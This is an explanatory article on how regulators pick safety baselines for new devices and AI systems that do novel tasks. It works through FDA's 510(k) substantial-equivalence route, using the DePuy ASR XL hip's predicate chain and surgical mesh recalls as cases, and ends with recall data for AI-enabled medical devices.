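# Choosing a safety baseline for AI that does tasks without precedent

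## How a safety comparison works and what a new task lacks

Under a comparative safety criterion, a regulator accepts a system if it is at least as safe as a named comparator, within a stated margin. The baseline is the comparator together with its measured level of harm or error. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied such a rule to medical devices since 1976. For most devices it reviews, the maker has to show that the new one is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) reason similarly when they ask whether a program reads scans as well as a radiologist, or whether a new language model is more dangerous than the one before it.

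A safety comparison needs a baseline, but some AI systems do things that no person can do and no earlier machine did. Here, a task is novel when neither human performance nor an earlier technology provides a usable baseline. For such a task, a regulator can either look for a substitute comparator or set a target that doesn't depend on a comparison, and that choice can determine whether the system passes.

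### The rule as a formula

In symbols, a system passes if

h(new) ≤ h(base) + m

where h(new) is the new system's rate of harm, h(base) is the baseline's rate, and m is the non-inferiority margin: how much worse than the baseline the new system may be and still pass. With m at zero, the new system must do no worse. A regulator might allow a small positive margin for a device that is cheaper or easier on patients. A negative margin amounts to a demand for improvement.

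Both rates have to count the same harm, and a good deal depends on which harm that is. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a study of liver scans in which Jensen and colleagues compared ordinary CT images with images that an AI program had reconstructed from a lower dose of X-rays. Three readers gave the AI images slightly better marks for quality, 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4. But they found 159 of 161 liver tumours on the ordinary images and only 136 on the AI images. If h counts poor-looking images, the new method passes. If h counts missed tumours, it fails by 14 percentage points. (The study changed the dose and the software together, so nobody can tell from it which of the two lost the tumours.)

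### Choosing the comparator

A regulator can compare a system with a person who does the task now, with an earlier technology, or with not deploying the system at all. The last comparison is the basis for marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what exists without it. Within each kind of comparison, the regulator must also choose a specific baseline, most obviously when comparing with people, who differ a lot in skill.

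The choice of baseline can decide whether the same AI system passes or fails. In an example with invented numbers, a system that reads chest scans misses 8 in every 100 early lung tumours, and the regulator allows it to miss at most 1 more per 100 than the baseline. If the baseline is the median clinician, who misses 10, the limit is 11 and the system passes. If the baseline is a panel of specialists reading together, which misses 4, the limit is 5 and the system fails.

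Suppose no clinician can see tumours this early, so there is no human or machine rate to put in the formula. The regulator might instead use the situation without the system as the baseline, in which all 100 tumours go unfound. The AI then passes easily, but so would one that missed 90. Suppose the AI also raises a false alarm for 5 in every 100 healthy people, some of whom go on to have a needless biopsy. Without the system nobody gets such an alarm, so the baseline is zero, the limit is 1, and the AI fails. Compared with having no system, almost any useful system will reduce some harms and add others, so the regulator has to weigh a tumour found against a needless biopsy, a judgement the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

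Sampling error complicates even the easy case. Regulators can only estimate the true rates, so they usually pass a system only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for h(new) − h(base) is below m. In the earlier example, the median clinician misses 10 tumours in 100 and the AI misses 8. If a trial finds these same rates using 200 tumours for the AI and a separate 200 for the clinicians, the upper end of the interval is 3.6 points above zero. The AI did better than the clinicians in the trial, but the result doesn't show that it is within the margin of 1 point. Showing that would take about 700 tumours on each side. A looser margin would reduce the size and cost of the trial, but it would let in worse systems.

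### Three ways to lack a precedent

People call a task unprecedented in at least three situations, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes no human can do the task. For example, an AI system might identify patients who have a hidden disease from recordings that look normal to every clinician. There is then no human error rate to compare with, and someone still has to establish which of the system's answers were right. That requires a reference standard, the measurement or later outcome that a tester treats as the truth when scoring accuracy. In studies of patients, as Delfino and colleagues explain, the reference standard may come from another imaging method or from the consensus of an expert panel. A panel does not work if the experts cannot see what the system detects, because the system would be scored as wrong when it correctly disagreed with them. The tester then needs a different measurement,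 or has to wait and see who falls ill.

In other cases, people have long done the task but no machine has, so the obvious baseline is human performance. Whether a regulator can use that baseline depends on the law. Under the main US route for medical devices, the comparator must be another legally marketed device, so a radiologist does not qualify, even if her performance is well documented.

A task can also have a long history without anyone having measured how safely it was done. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers evaluate many AI systems against human or automated systems that were never formally certified. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. With an uncertified baseline, the argument is reduced to "no worse than baseline",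 which in their view weakens its deductive foundation because it has to rely on statistical inference. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. An agency in that position may have decades of decisions by its staff but no count of how many were mistaken. This kind of missing precedent is the easiest to fix, because the agency can commission a study of its staff before replacing them, though it mostly loses that chance afterwards.

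A task is fully novel only when there is no safety data for humans or machines doing it, either because nobody did the task or because nobody measured it.

### How US law compares devices

Congress brought medical devices under general federal review with the Medical Device Amendments of May 28, 1976. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, good manufacturing practice and a ban on misleading labels. Class II devices need more, and regulators know enough about them to write special controls for the type, such as performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after sale. Class III is for devices for which neither set of controls is known to suffice and which support life, are of substantial importance in preventing harm to health,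 or present "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury". None of these definitions includes a number for tolerable risk.

A device that is new since 1976 starts in class III by default. The usual way out of class III is clearance under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker notifies FDA at least 90 days before it intends to sell the device and names a predicate, an earlier device for FDA to compare with the new one. If FDA finds the two substantially equivalent, the new device is placed in the predicate's class and must meet the same requirements.

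Substantial equivalence has a precise meaning in the U.S. Code. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have either the same technological characteristics, or different ones together with information showing that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device and that it does "not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness". In FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the agency's guidance for makers and its own reviewers, the test becomes a flowchart:

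| Decision point | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the predicate legally marketed? | Go to 2 | Not equivalent |
| 2 | Do the devices have the same intended use? | Go to 3 | Not equivalent |
| 3 | Do they have the same technological characteristics? | Equivalent | Go to 4 |
| 4 | Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | Not equivalent | Go to 5a |
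| 5a | Are the methods for testing the differences acceptable? | Go to 5b | Not equivalent |
| 5b | Do the data demonstrate equivalence? | Equivalent | Not equivalent |

A new task should show up at points 2 and 4. A device's intended use is its general purpose, which covers the more specific "indications for use", meaning the disease and the patients. A new indication can fall within the old purpose, but not if it raises questions that comparison with the predicate cannot answer. In one of the guidance's examples, FDA has cleared a surgical device for ablating (destroying) heart tissue, and its maker now wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. The technology is similar, but the treatment needs a complex pattern of burns, with added risks to the heart's electrical system, and only a study of patients can show whether it works. FDA treats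 this as a new intended use and requires premarket approval. In such cases, FDA writes, the predicate is not an adequate "proxy" for an independent judgement of safety and effectiveness.

A comparison fails at point 4 if the new device's technology raises a different question, meaning one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. For example, if a maker replaces a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with a laser, the purpose stays the same, but reviewers now have to ask what heat does to an embryo, which they didn't have to ask about the mechanical tool. The comparison ends there, before anyone looks at performance data.

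Devices seldom fail these tests. New devices commonly differ in technology from their predicates, yet FDA reports that it rarely refuses equivalence at point 4, and that only about 10% of refusals rest on a new intended use. Makers who expect a refusal may never file, so these figures don't prove that FDA is lax. Still, by FDA's own account, most of the devices this system handles are variations on older ones.

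The maker also has considerable influence over the baseline because it proposes the predicate, which can be any legally marketed class I or class II device, old or recent. It may cite several predicates, but it may not create a comparator by combining the intended use of one device with the technology of another, a tactic known as the "split predicate". FDA can reject a predicate as inappropriate.

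The 510(k) test looks rather loose compared with the formula. The statutory phrase is "as safe and effective as", with no margin and no prescribed way to measure the two rates. Often reviewers do not have two rates to compare. They start with descriptions of design and materials, and move on to bench tests, then animal studies, and finally clinical data only if the earlier evidence is not enough. In 2014 FDA's main device office was requesting clinical data for fewer than 10% of submissions. By law the agency may ask only for the minimum information the decision requires, which it calls the least burdensome principle. So reviewers usually infer from the similar design, and from bench tests of the differences, that the new device will not do more harm than the old one. This inference is reasonable for a slightly altered catheter but weaker for software that has learned its behaviour from data,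 because two programs with the same description can fail on different patients.

Most imaging devices in radiology nevertheless take this route, and radiology accounts for the majority of the more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices that FDA has allowed onto the market. According to Delfino and colleagues, who work at the agency, many imaging products enter the market with very general indications, based on laboratory tests and overall ratings of image quality. Their makers generally do not supply figures for particular clinical tasks. Delfino and colleagues explain that a scanner has so many uses that a clinical study for each would be far too burdensome. They also warn doctors not to assume that anyone has evaluated every use.

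### Devices without a predicate

When FDA finds a device not equivalent because the data were weak, the maker can come back with better data. But when the reason is that there is no predicate, the use is new, or the technology raises different questions, the device stays in class III. FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021) explains that a new type of device goes into class III regardless of its risk, because nothing like it was on the market before. A harmless new device would therefore have to go through the same approval as an artificial heart.

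Congress dealt with this in 1997 by creating De Novo classification, a route for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. At first a maker could apply only after FDA had rejected its 510(k). Since 2012 it has been able to apply directly if it concludes that no suitable predicate exists. The maker describes the device, lists the probable risks to health that it knows of or reasonably should know of, and proposes a control for each. FDA then has 120 days to classify the device by the statutory test of whether general or special controls give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. FDA may decline if it finds a usable predicate or if the risk is too high.

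This test uses a list of risks in place of a comparator. With a novel task, that list is the weak point, because such lists usually come from experience with earlier devices. Only the first device of its type lacks a comparator. Once FDA grants a request, the maker can sell the device immediately, the agency creates a classification for its type, and later makers can use the device as a predicate. The performance FDA accepts from the first device therefore strongly influences the baseline for those that follow.

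High-risk devices go through premarket approval, which FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes as the most stringent type of application the agency requires. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. This normally means laboratory studies and clinical investigations, with data on each subject, adverse reactions and device failures. Reviewers weigh probable benefit against probable injury for the patients and conditions on the label, and FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies* also lists the device's reliability as a factor. A trial may well have a control group, but FDA judges the device on its own evidence, so the maker cannot win approval by showing that it matches one already on sale.

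### Recalls

If a device is found to be defective or dangerous after sale, the firm may recall it on its own initiative, at FDA's request or under an FDA order. FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* defines three classes of recall. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm to health or death. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have a remote possibility of causing serious harm. Class III covers products that are unlikely to cause harm. Device classes are numbered in the opposite order, with class I devices carrying the least risk.

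A recall does not necessarily disqualify a device as a comparator, or "predicate." The U.S. Code bars a predicate that FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated, but it does not bar a device merely because its maker withdrew it voluntarily. FDA's model 510(k) summary includes a line stating that the predicate has had no design-related recall, but FDA notes that makers may omit it.

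### Why regulators compare

The comparative route to market, 510(k), is cheaper than the alternatives. For fiscal 2027 the standard fees in FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* are $28,653 for a 510(k), $191,020 for a De Novo request and $636,732 for premarket approval. A maker who needs no clinical trial also saves the cost of the trial. As the lower cost would suggest, most makers use 510(k). According to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, the agency received 4,151 510(k) submissions in fiscal 2025 and 69 De Novo requests, a ratio of about sixty to one. It also received 581 premarket approval filings, including supplements to earlier approvals. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a defence of the comparative standard for most devices, put the share of reviewed devices that reach the market through 510(k) at 98%.

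A comparison also lets the regulator point to a product that doctors and patients already accept, instead of having to state in public how many missed tumours or failed implants are tolerable and defend the figure. The method suits small improvements. FDA expects more evidence as a device differs more from its predicate, so a maker who changes one feature mostly has to account for that feature, and patients get a steady supply of slightly better devices. But the method penalises large improvements. Even if the laser for dissecting embryos were far better than the mechanical tool, its maker would lose the cheaper route.

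The comparison requires less new evidence because it relies on what was already decided about the predicate. FDA's position is that it relies in part on an earlier determination that the predicate was reasonably safe and effective. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review of the programme by the Institute of Medicine, the US body that then advised the government on health, reports that a finding of equivalence establishes only that the new device is as safe and effective as its predicate. It adds that no one had systematically assessed the individual devices on sale before 1976, from which the predicates descend. The two accounts can both be true, because expert panels did sort the older types of device into classes, but deciding what controls a type needs doesn't establish that each product within it is safe and effective. The review's objection has less force for devices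 whose line began with a De Novo grant, because FDA did examine the first device in those lines.

According to the Institute of Medicine, Congress meant the 510(k) process as a "short-term expedient" while FDA classified everything on the market. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 instead let makers claim equivalence to devices that arrived after 1976, which FDA says put existing practice into law. A device cleared this year can be judged equivalent to one from last year, which was judged equivalent to an earlier one, and small losses can add up along this predicate chain. For many products, the chain starts with a device from before 1976 that FDA never reviewed before it went on sale.

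## A recalled hip implant and its line of predicates

On August 23, 2010, DePuy Orthopaedics, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began a worldwide recall of an artificial hip called the ASR XL because too many patients needed a second operation within a few years. The hip has a metal ball, on a stem in the thigh bone, that turns in a metal cup in the pelvis. FDA had cleared it without a clinical study. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) used FDA's database and freedom-of-information office to trace the hip's predicates, then the predicates of those predicates, and so on. They went back more than five decades and counted 95 devices, including 52 cups and 15 balls and sleeves (a sleeve joins the ball to the stem).

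The line ends in three metal-on-metal hips that surgeons used before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Makers had discontinued all three long before FDA cleared the ASR XL. According to a passage from the article in RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), they did so because these hips were much more likely than others to need revision, a further operation to replace or remove the implant.

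Doctors learned how badly the ASR was doing mainly from joint registries, which record hip operations across a country and the revisions that follow. *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of British press coverage, dates the first Australian report of high revision rates for the ASR line to 2007. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the ASR XL's revision rate at about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements together. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019) reports that surgeons at one Chinese centre had revised 18 of 74 ASR hips after an average follow-up of just over seven years. The two metal surfaces wore each other down and released cobalt and chromium into the tissue and blood.

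DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, giving "declining demand" as a reason, and recalled it worldwide the next year because of the British figures. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR XL Acetabular Cup System (Uni Femoral)* (2011) attributes the recall to the device's design and rates it class II, so a count of only class I recalls will miss it.

### How each comparison passed

Some of FDA's files on the ASR and its predicates are easy to find because Innolitics, a consultancy on device regulation, republishes them. These files contain the makers' own summaries of the evidence.

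| FDA clearance | Device | Ball diameter | Main change | Patient data in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | DePuy Pinnacle metal liner | 28 mm | Fits a different outer shell | None |
| July 2001 | Wright TRANSCEND | 28–36 mm | New metal-on-metal system | Trial with two-year results |
| July 2002 | Wright TRANSCEND, larger sizes | 38–54 mm | One-piece cup, larger balls | The trial of the smaller version |
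| August 2005 | DePuy ASR | 39–55 mm | DePuy's own one-piece cup | None |
| July 2008 | DePuy ASR XL | 57–63 mm | Still larger balls and cups | None |

The Pinnacle liner was the inner surface of a two-part cup. According to Innolitics' *Pinnacle Metal-on-Metal Acetabular Cup Liners*, DePuy described it as "nearly identical" to a liner that FDA had already cleared, with minor changes to fit another shell.

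The only trial in the table was for a rival company's hip, Wright Medical's TRANSCEND. Wright reported, in a summary that Innolitics republishes, that the share of implants still in place after two years was "no worse than" in the Dobbs cohort, a group of older metal-on-metal hips. This comparative safety criterion had a weak baseline. *Survivorship of total hip replacements*, the study of that cohort, covered 173 hips "of various developmental designs" that surgeons at the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in England implanted between 1963 and 1972. On average, surgeons removed 5.5% of them a year, and only 53% were still in place after 11 years. The study also covered 248 hips with a metal ball and a plastic cup, of which surgeons removed only 1.5% a year.

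At these average rates, about 25% of the metal-on-metal hips would have come out within five years, against about 7% of the metal-on-plastic ones. The true five-year figures may have been lower, since loosening became more frequent with time. So the ASR XL, at 13%, would probably have passed against a baseline of the old metal-on-metal hips and failed against one of metal-on-plastic hips. Wright had an argument for comparing metal with metal, because the two designs were alike. But a patient choosing a hip in 2001 could have had a plastic cup instead, so the comparison that mattered to her was with metal-on-plastic hips.

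Wright also left out one hospital where the implants had done significantly worse, on the grounds that the surgeons there had problems with their technique. That may well have been the cause, but surgeons with imperfect technique also use a hip after it goes on sale, so excluding their results makes the new device look safer than it will be in practice.

In 2002 Wright replaced the two-piece cup with a single piece of metal, which left room for much larger balls. A larger ball should allow more movement and slip out of the cup less often. In Innolitics' *Metal Transcend Articulation System (Larger Sizes)*, Wright gave no results from patients who had received the larger balls. It resubmitted the trial of the smaller balls, pointed to the same materials, intended use and reported wear rates, and wrote that it expected similar success.

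DePuy could then cite Wright's larger hip as a predicate for the ASR. It also named the Pinnacle liners, which were metal-on-metal but took balls of only 28 or 36 mm, and its own Ultima ball and sleeves. DePuy's *510(k) Summary* (2005) based equivalence on similarities in design, materials and intended use, and FDA agreed on August 5, 2005. According to Innolitics' *DePuy Pinnacle Acetabular Cup System, ESL Marathon Polyethylene Liners*, FDA had originally cleared the Ultima ball for half-hip replacement, in which the metal ball moves against the patient's own socket. In 2004 it allowed the ball in a total hip with a plastic-lined cup. A year later DePuy used the Ultima parts to support its case for a hip with no plastic in it. This is a form of baseline drift, a gradual change in the accepted level of safety, or in the function compared, over a series of comparisons that each pass.

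The last steps look the most harmless. In January 2008 FDA cleared a version of the ASR cup that was, according to Innolitics, identical to the first except for three added spikes. Then, on July 2, it cleared the ASR XL. DePuy cited seven predicates this time, among them both of its earlier ASR cups. In Innolitics' *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System*, the company described the change as simply adding sizes and maintained that it raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness. The Australian registry had been reporting high revision rates for the ASR line since the year before. (Ardaugh and colleagues give July 2008 as the date when FDA cleared the ASR XL. That is right for the largest sizes, but FDA had already cleared the same design with smaller balls in 2005.)

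The older Pinnacle liners had been predicates for the ASR. In August 2006 DePuy prepared a submission for new Pinnacle liners and, as Innolitics shows, listed the ASR among their predicates, so each product was now part of the evidence for the other.

### What nobody had tested

FDA found the ASR XL equivalent to its predicates in its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its ball size, which was similar but larger. Ardaugh and colleagues object that no earlier device had combined all three, which they call a split predicate. But according to FDA's files, Wright's larger TRANSCEND already had a porous outer surface, a metal-on-metal joint and balls of up to 54 mm, 1 mm smaller than the largest ball in the 2005 ASR. The trial Wright used to support that hip, however, had balls no wider than 36 mm in a different kind of cup. The untested combination therefore seems to have entered the line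 of predicates in 2002, and DePuy built on it three years later. None of the summaries in the table reports results from patients with a large metal ball in a one-piece metal cup.

It isn't clear that FDA's reviewers broke their own rules. Under the substantial equivalence test, a new technology fails early if it raises a different safety question from its predicates. A larger metal ball raises the question of how fast the metal will wear, but so did every metal-on-metal predicate, though the answer for a larger ball might be different. The shape of the cup raises the same question. Engineers who examined failed ASR hips later blamed much of the wear on the shallow cup, which let the ball press on the rim. DePuy's summaries give the cup's diameter, metal and coating but not its depth, so a reviewer who compared only the listed features would have found a close match.

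Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have caught the problem, because the ASR's excess revisions were evident in the Australian registry after nine months and then grew sharply. A trial would need only about 110 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between revision rates of 13% and 3%. But these are five-year rates, and a manufacturer would not want to wait five years before selling an implant. A two-year trial would have needed more patients, because fewer implants fail that early. A registry can detect a problem sooner because it follows so many people, but only after they have received the implant.

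In fairness to the companies, many surgeons around 2002 thought metal-on-metal hips were promising. Plastic cups shed particles too, and some of the old metal hips had lasted very well. *Long-term survival of McKee-Farrar total hip prostheses* (2002) followed 153 hips implanted by one surgeon between 1969 and 1973 and estimated that 84% survived for 20 years and 74% for 28. The study recommended the newer metal-on-metal designs as a possible option, especially for younger patients. These results are evidence against the claim that the McKee-Farrar was simply a bad hip. However, one surgeon's patients may not be typical, and a surgical device's baseline depends partly on who implants it.

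The optimism was wrong for more than one product. Citeline's *Metal-On-Metal Hips Get Failing Grade In New Registry Analysis* describes an analysis of over 400,000 hips that left out the ASR and still found notably more revisions at five years with metal-on-metal hips than with metal-on-plastic or ceramic ones. If the whole type was worse, even a careful FDA comparison of one metal-on-metal hip with another could not have revealed it.

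### Devices from before 1976

When Congress brought medical devices under federal review in 1976, thousands of products were already in use. It could not take them all off the market while FDA examined them, so it let them stay. But requiring only new devices to prove their safety would have left the market to the makers of the old ones. Congress therefore let in a new device on the same terms if it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

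A maker of a high-risk (class III) device normally needs premarket approval, but for types that existed before 1976 the law allowed 510(k) clearance until FDA either moved the type to a lower class or called for approval applications. Metal-on-metal hips reached patients this way, though most people associate 510(k) with infusion pumps and surgical tools. In 1990 Congress told FDA to set a schedule for dealing with the remaining types. Ardaugh and colleagues found that 19 types of class III device, including metal-on-metal hips, could still use 510(k) at the end of 2012.

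The US Supreme Court considered what such a clearance means in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when the wire of her Medtronic pacemaker failed. When she sued under Florida law, Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the device barred her claims. The Court disagreed. It accepted the lower court's description of 510(k) as "focused on equivalence, not safety", and noted that FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval. FDA had let the pacemaker onto the market because it resembled an older one, and the Court did not consider this a federal requirement for a particular design.

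FDA cleared Lohr's pacemaker in 1982, eight years before Congress wrote the present definition of substantial equivalence into law, so the Court's remark does not fully describe later reviews. But its legal effect has lasted. Patients can generally sue over a cleared device, whereas in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Court blocked most such suits over devices with premarket approval. Thousands of Americans with ASR hips did sue, and in 2013 DePuy agreed to a settlement of about $2.5 billion, which paid for much of the harm that FDA had not measured before clearing the device.

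### A recalled sling and its descendants

Surgical mesh has a similar history. In 1996 FDA cleared Boston Scientific's ProteGen, a fabric sling that supports the urethra in women who leak urine. In January 1998 it cleared another sling, the TVT, for which ProteGen was a predicate. A year later Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen because the fabric was wearing through the vaginal wall in more patients than expected. The TVT stayed on sale, and other makers cited it as a predicate.

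The TVT did much better than its predicate. Surgeons have followed some patients for well over a decade and found good results, although many other women have sued over complications. A predicate's failure or success therefore doesn't prove that its descendant will turn out the same way. But Herper (2023), in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, reports research in which devices whose predicate had already had a class I recall were about six times as likely to be recalled themselves.

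Makers also used 510(k) to market mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, womb or rectum sags into the vagina. For this use, a surgeon inserts a larger piece of mesh through the vagina, and it serves a different purpose from mesh that holds up the urethra or closes a hernia. For about fifteen years, women received these implants based on how mesh had performed elsewhere in the body. FDA warned in 2011 that serious complications were not rare. It moved this use into class III in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling the products because they had not shown that the benefits outweighed the risks.

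The ProteGen sling was still a valid predicate after its recall because Boston Scientific had withdrawn it voluntarily, and the same could have been true of the ASR. A product can therefore still serve as a baseline after its maker stops selling it.

### The advice to replace 510(k)

FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine to review the programme, and in July 2011 the institute's committee recommended replacing it. The committee thought the law itself was at fault, because a process designed to establish equivalence could not reliably screen for safety and effectiveness, however it was adjusted. It advised FDA to put its limited resources into a new system that would combine review before sale with surveillance afterwards. The committee did not design that system, because it thought FDA first needed better data on how devices performed. It also did not claim that devices on the market were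 generally unsafe.

The FDA rejected the main recommendation on the day the report came out. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of its device centre, said the agency did not believe 510(k) should be eliminated but was open to ideas for improving it. AdvaMed, the trade association of the larger device makers, said the conclusions deserved no serious consideration from Congress or the administration. It objected that the committee wanted to replace a working programme with an untried one that nobody had specified. That was a fair criticism of the report as a plan, but it did not address the committee's point that finding a new device equivalent to one whose safety was never assessed does not assess the new device's safety.

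Ardaugh and his co-authors wanted something narrower than the institute did. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Redberg, a cardiologist at the university, called for both premarket approval and randomised trials for every high-risk device, because premarket approval does not always involve a randomised trial. The article also backed a public register of withdrawn devices, with the reason for each withdrawal.

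Congress kept 510(k). After the mesh recalls, Representative Edward Markey proposed a bill in 2012 to reform how FDA treated recalled predicates, but it did not pass. The FDA Safety and Innovation Act of that year made it easier for the agency to change a device's class or demand premarket approval, by letting it issue an order instead of writing a full regulation. FDA used this power for metal-on-metal total hips, proposing the change in January 2013 and completing it in February 2016, forty years after the law that first put off the decision. By then makers had largely stopped selling these hips in the United States.

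FDA has also tried to improve the choice of predicates. Its 2014 guidance ruled out split predicates, and a 2023 draft advises makers to avoid predicates with a design-related recall or a known, unfixed safety problem, though the statute still permits them. FDA made a more basic change in 2019, when it opened an optional version of 510(k) in which a maker shows that its device meets fixed performance criteria instead of testing it directly against a predicate. FDA offers this option only for device types it understands well enough to set those criteria.

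## What recalls show about devices cleared by comparison

The ASR hip and the ProteGen sling are well known because they failed, so they can't show how often a bad predicate leads to a bad device. To find out, researchers have studied FDA's public records of clearances and recalls, which cover tens of thousands of devices.

### Devices with recalled predicates

The sixfold risk that Herper reported comes from Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*. They examined all 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify the predicates of 127 devices, and 56 of those 127 (44.1%) had used a predicate with a class I recall of its own. Of the 156 devices, 104 had themselves served as predicates for a total of 265 newer devices. For 50 of these 104 (48.1%), at least one of the newer devices also had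 a class I recall.

Neither percentage means much alone, because the team picked the 156 devices for having failed. Perhaps 44% of all devices have a recalled predicate, in which case the figure for these devices would be unremarkable. Kadakia and colleagues therefore compared devices that had recalled predicates with matched controls, and found that their risk of a later class I recall was 6.4 times the controls' risk (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

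That ratio is large, but the underlying risk is small. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 0.8% of the devices FDA cleared through 510(k) from 2008 to 2017 had a class I recall. If that is roughly the ordinary risk, 6.4 times as much is about 5%, so about 95% of devices with a recalled predicate would never have a class I recall.

Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, started instead with 35,176 devices that FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. They used an algorithm to extract the predicates from the public documents and found that the average device cited 2.6. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) had had a class I or class II recall.

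Devices that cited three or more predicates with open recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8), or about 21% compared with 11%. But the first group was only 0.8% of the sample, or about 280 devices. Even if the predicates caused the whole excess, it would be about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. Almost 94% of devices cited no predicate with an open recall. Kadakia's 44% is much higher because it covers only devices that had already failed and counts predicates' past class I recalls as well as open ones.

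Devices with more predicates were more likely to be recalled. An increase of one standard deviation in the number cited was associated with a rise of 1.25 percentage points in the chance of recall. A maker may need several predicates because no single earlier device has all the features of the new one, as with the ASR XL, which cited seven. The link may also arise because complicated devices need more predicates and have more ways to break.

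The result on age is harder to reconcile with the hip story. Everhart and colleagues found that when the newest predicate was older by one standard deviation, the probability of a recall was 0.78 percentage points lower. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from the simplest account of baseline drift, in which an old predicate should be a bad sign because a maker who cites one has only to match an old standard.

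One likely reason is that the faults of an old device that makers still cite have had years to come out, while a predicate cleared two years ago may have faults nobody has found yet. Another is that products that change quickly, such as software, tend to cite recent predicates and may have more recalls for unrelated reasons. Someone who believes in drift could also answer that recent predicates mean more comparisons. If each device in a line cites one from two years before, the line goes through five comparisons in a decade, each of which can allow a small loss of safety, while a device that cites a ten-year-old predicate goes through only one. Everhart and colleagues measured the age of predicates and not the number of comparisons, so their result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

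### Recalls of AI devices

FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, and at least four teams have looked up their recalls. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, covered the 903 devices listed by the end of August 2024. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the same devices in more depth. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, had 950 devices, and Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, had 878. Their headline numbers look as if they came from different industries:

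| Study | Devices | Unit counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues; Ren and colleagues | 903, listed by August 2024 | Devices with a recall | 43 (4.8%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 950, checked in November 2024 | Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) |
| Lee and colleagues | The same 950 | Pairs of a recall and a device | 182 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878, through 510(k) only, to March 2024 | Recalls, sorted by root cause | 162 |

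Most of the disagreement comes from the unit being counted. In Lee's count, a device with three recalls adds three events, and a recall covering five devices adds five. The recalled devices averaged three events each. Chen and colleagues also counted recalls, and a recall in their data can have more than one root cause, so dividing 162 by 878 does not show that 18% of AI devices failed.

However, Lee and colleagues found 60 recalled devices, while Windecker and colleagues found 43. Lee and colleagues had 47 more devices and about three more months, but that probably doesn't explain all 17 extra recalled devices. The rest of the gap may come from how the two groups searched. Lee and colleagues matched every device against FDA's recall database, whereas Windecker and colleagues collected recalls along with everything else FDA's website had on each device.

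Neither 4.8% nor 6.3% is high for medical devices. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found that 5,355 of the 48,376 devices FDA cleared through 510(k) from 2008 to 2023 had been recalled, or 11.1%. But half of those devices had been on the market for more than nine years, and many AI devices are much newer, so they have had less time to be recalled. Allowing for time on the market, Lee and colleagues estimated that 8.2% of AI devices are recalled within five years. For 510(k) devices in general, Dubin and colleagues estimated 12.6% within nine years. About three quarters of AI devices are radiology devices, and in Dubin's data 16.1% of radiology devices were recalled, compared with 10.7% in orthopaedics, the reference specialty. AI devices don't look obviously worse or better than similar devices.

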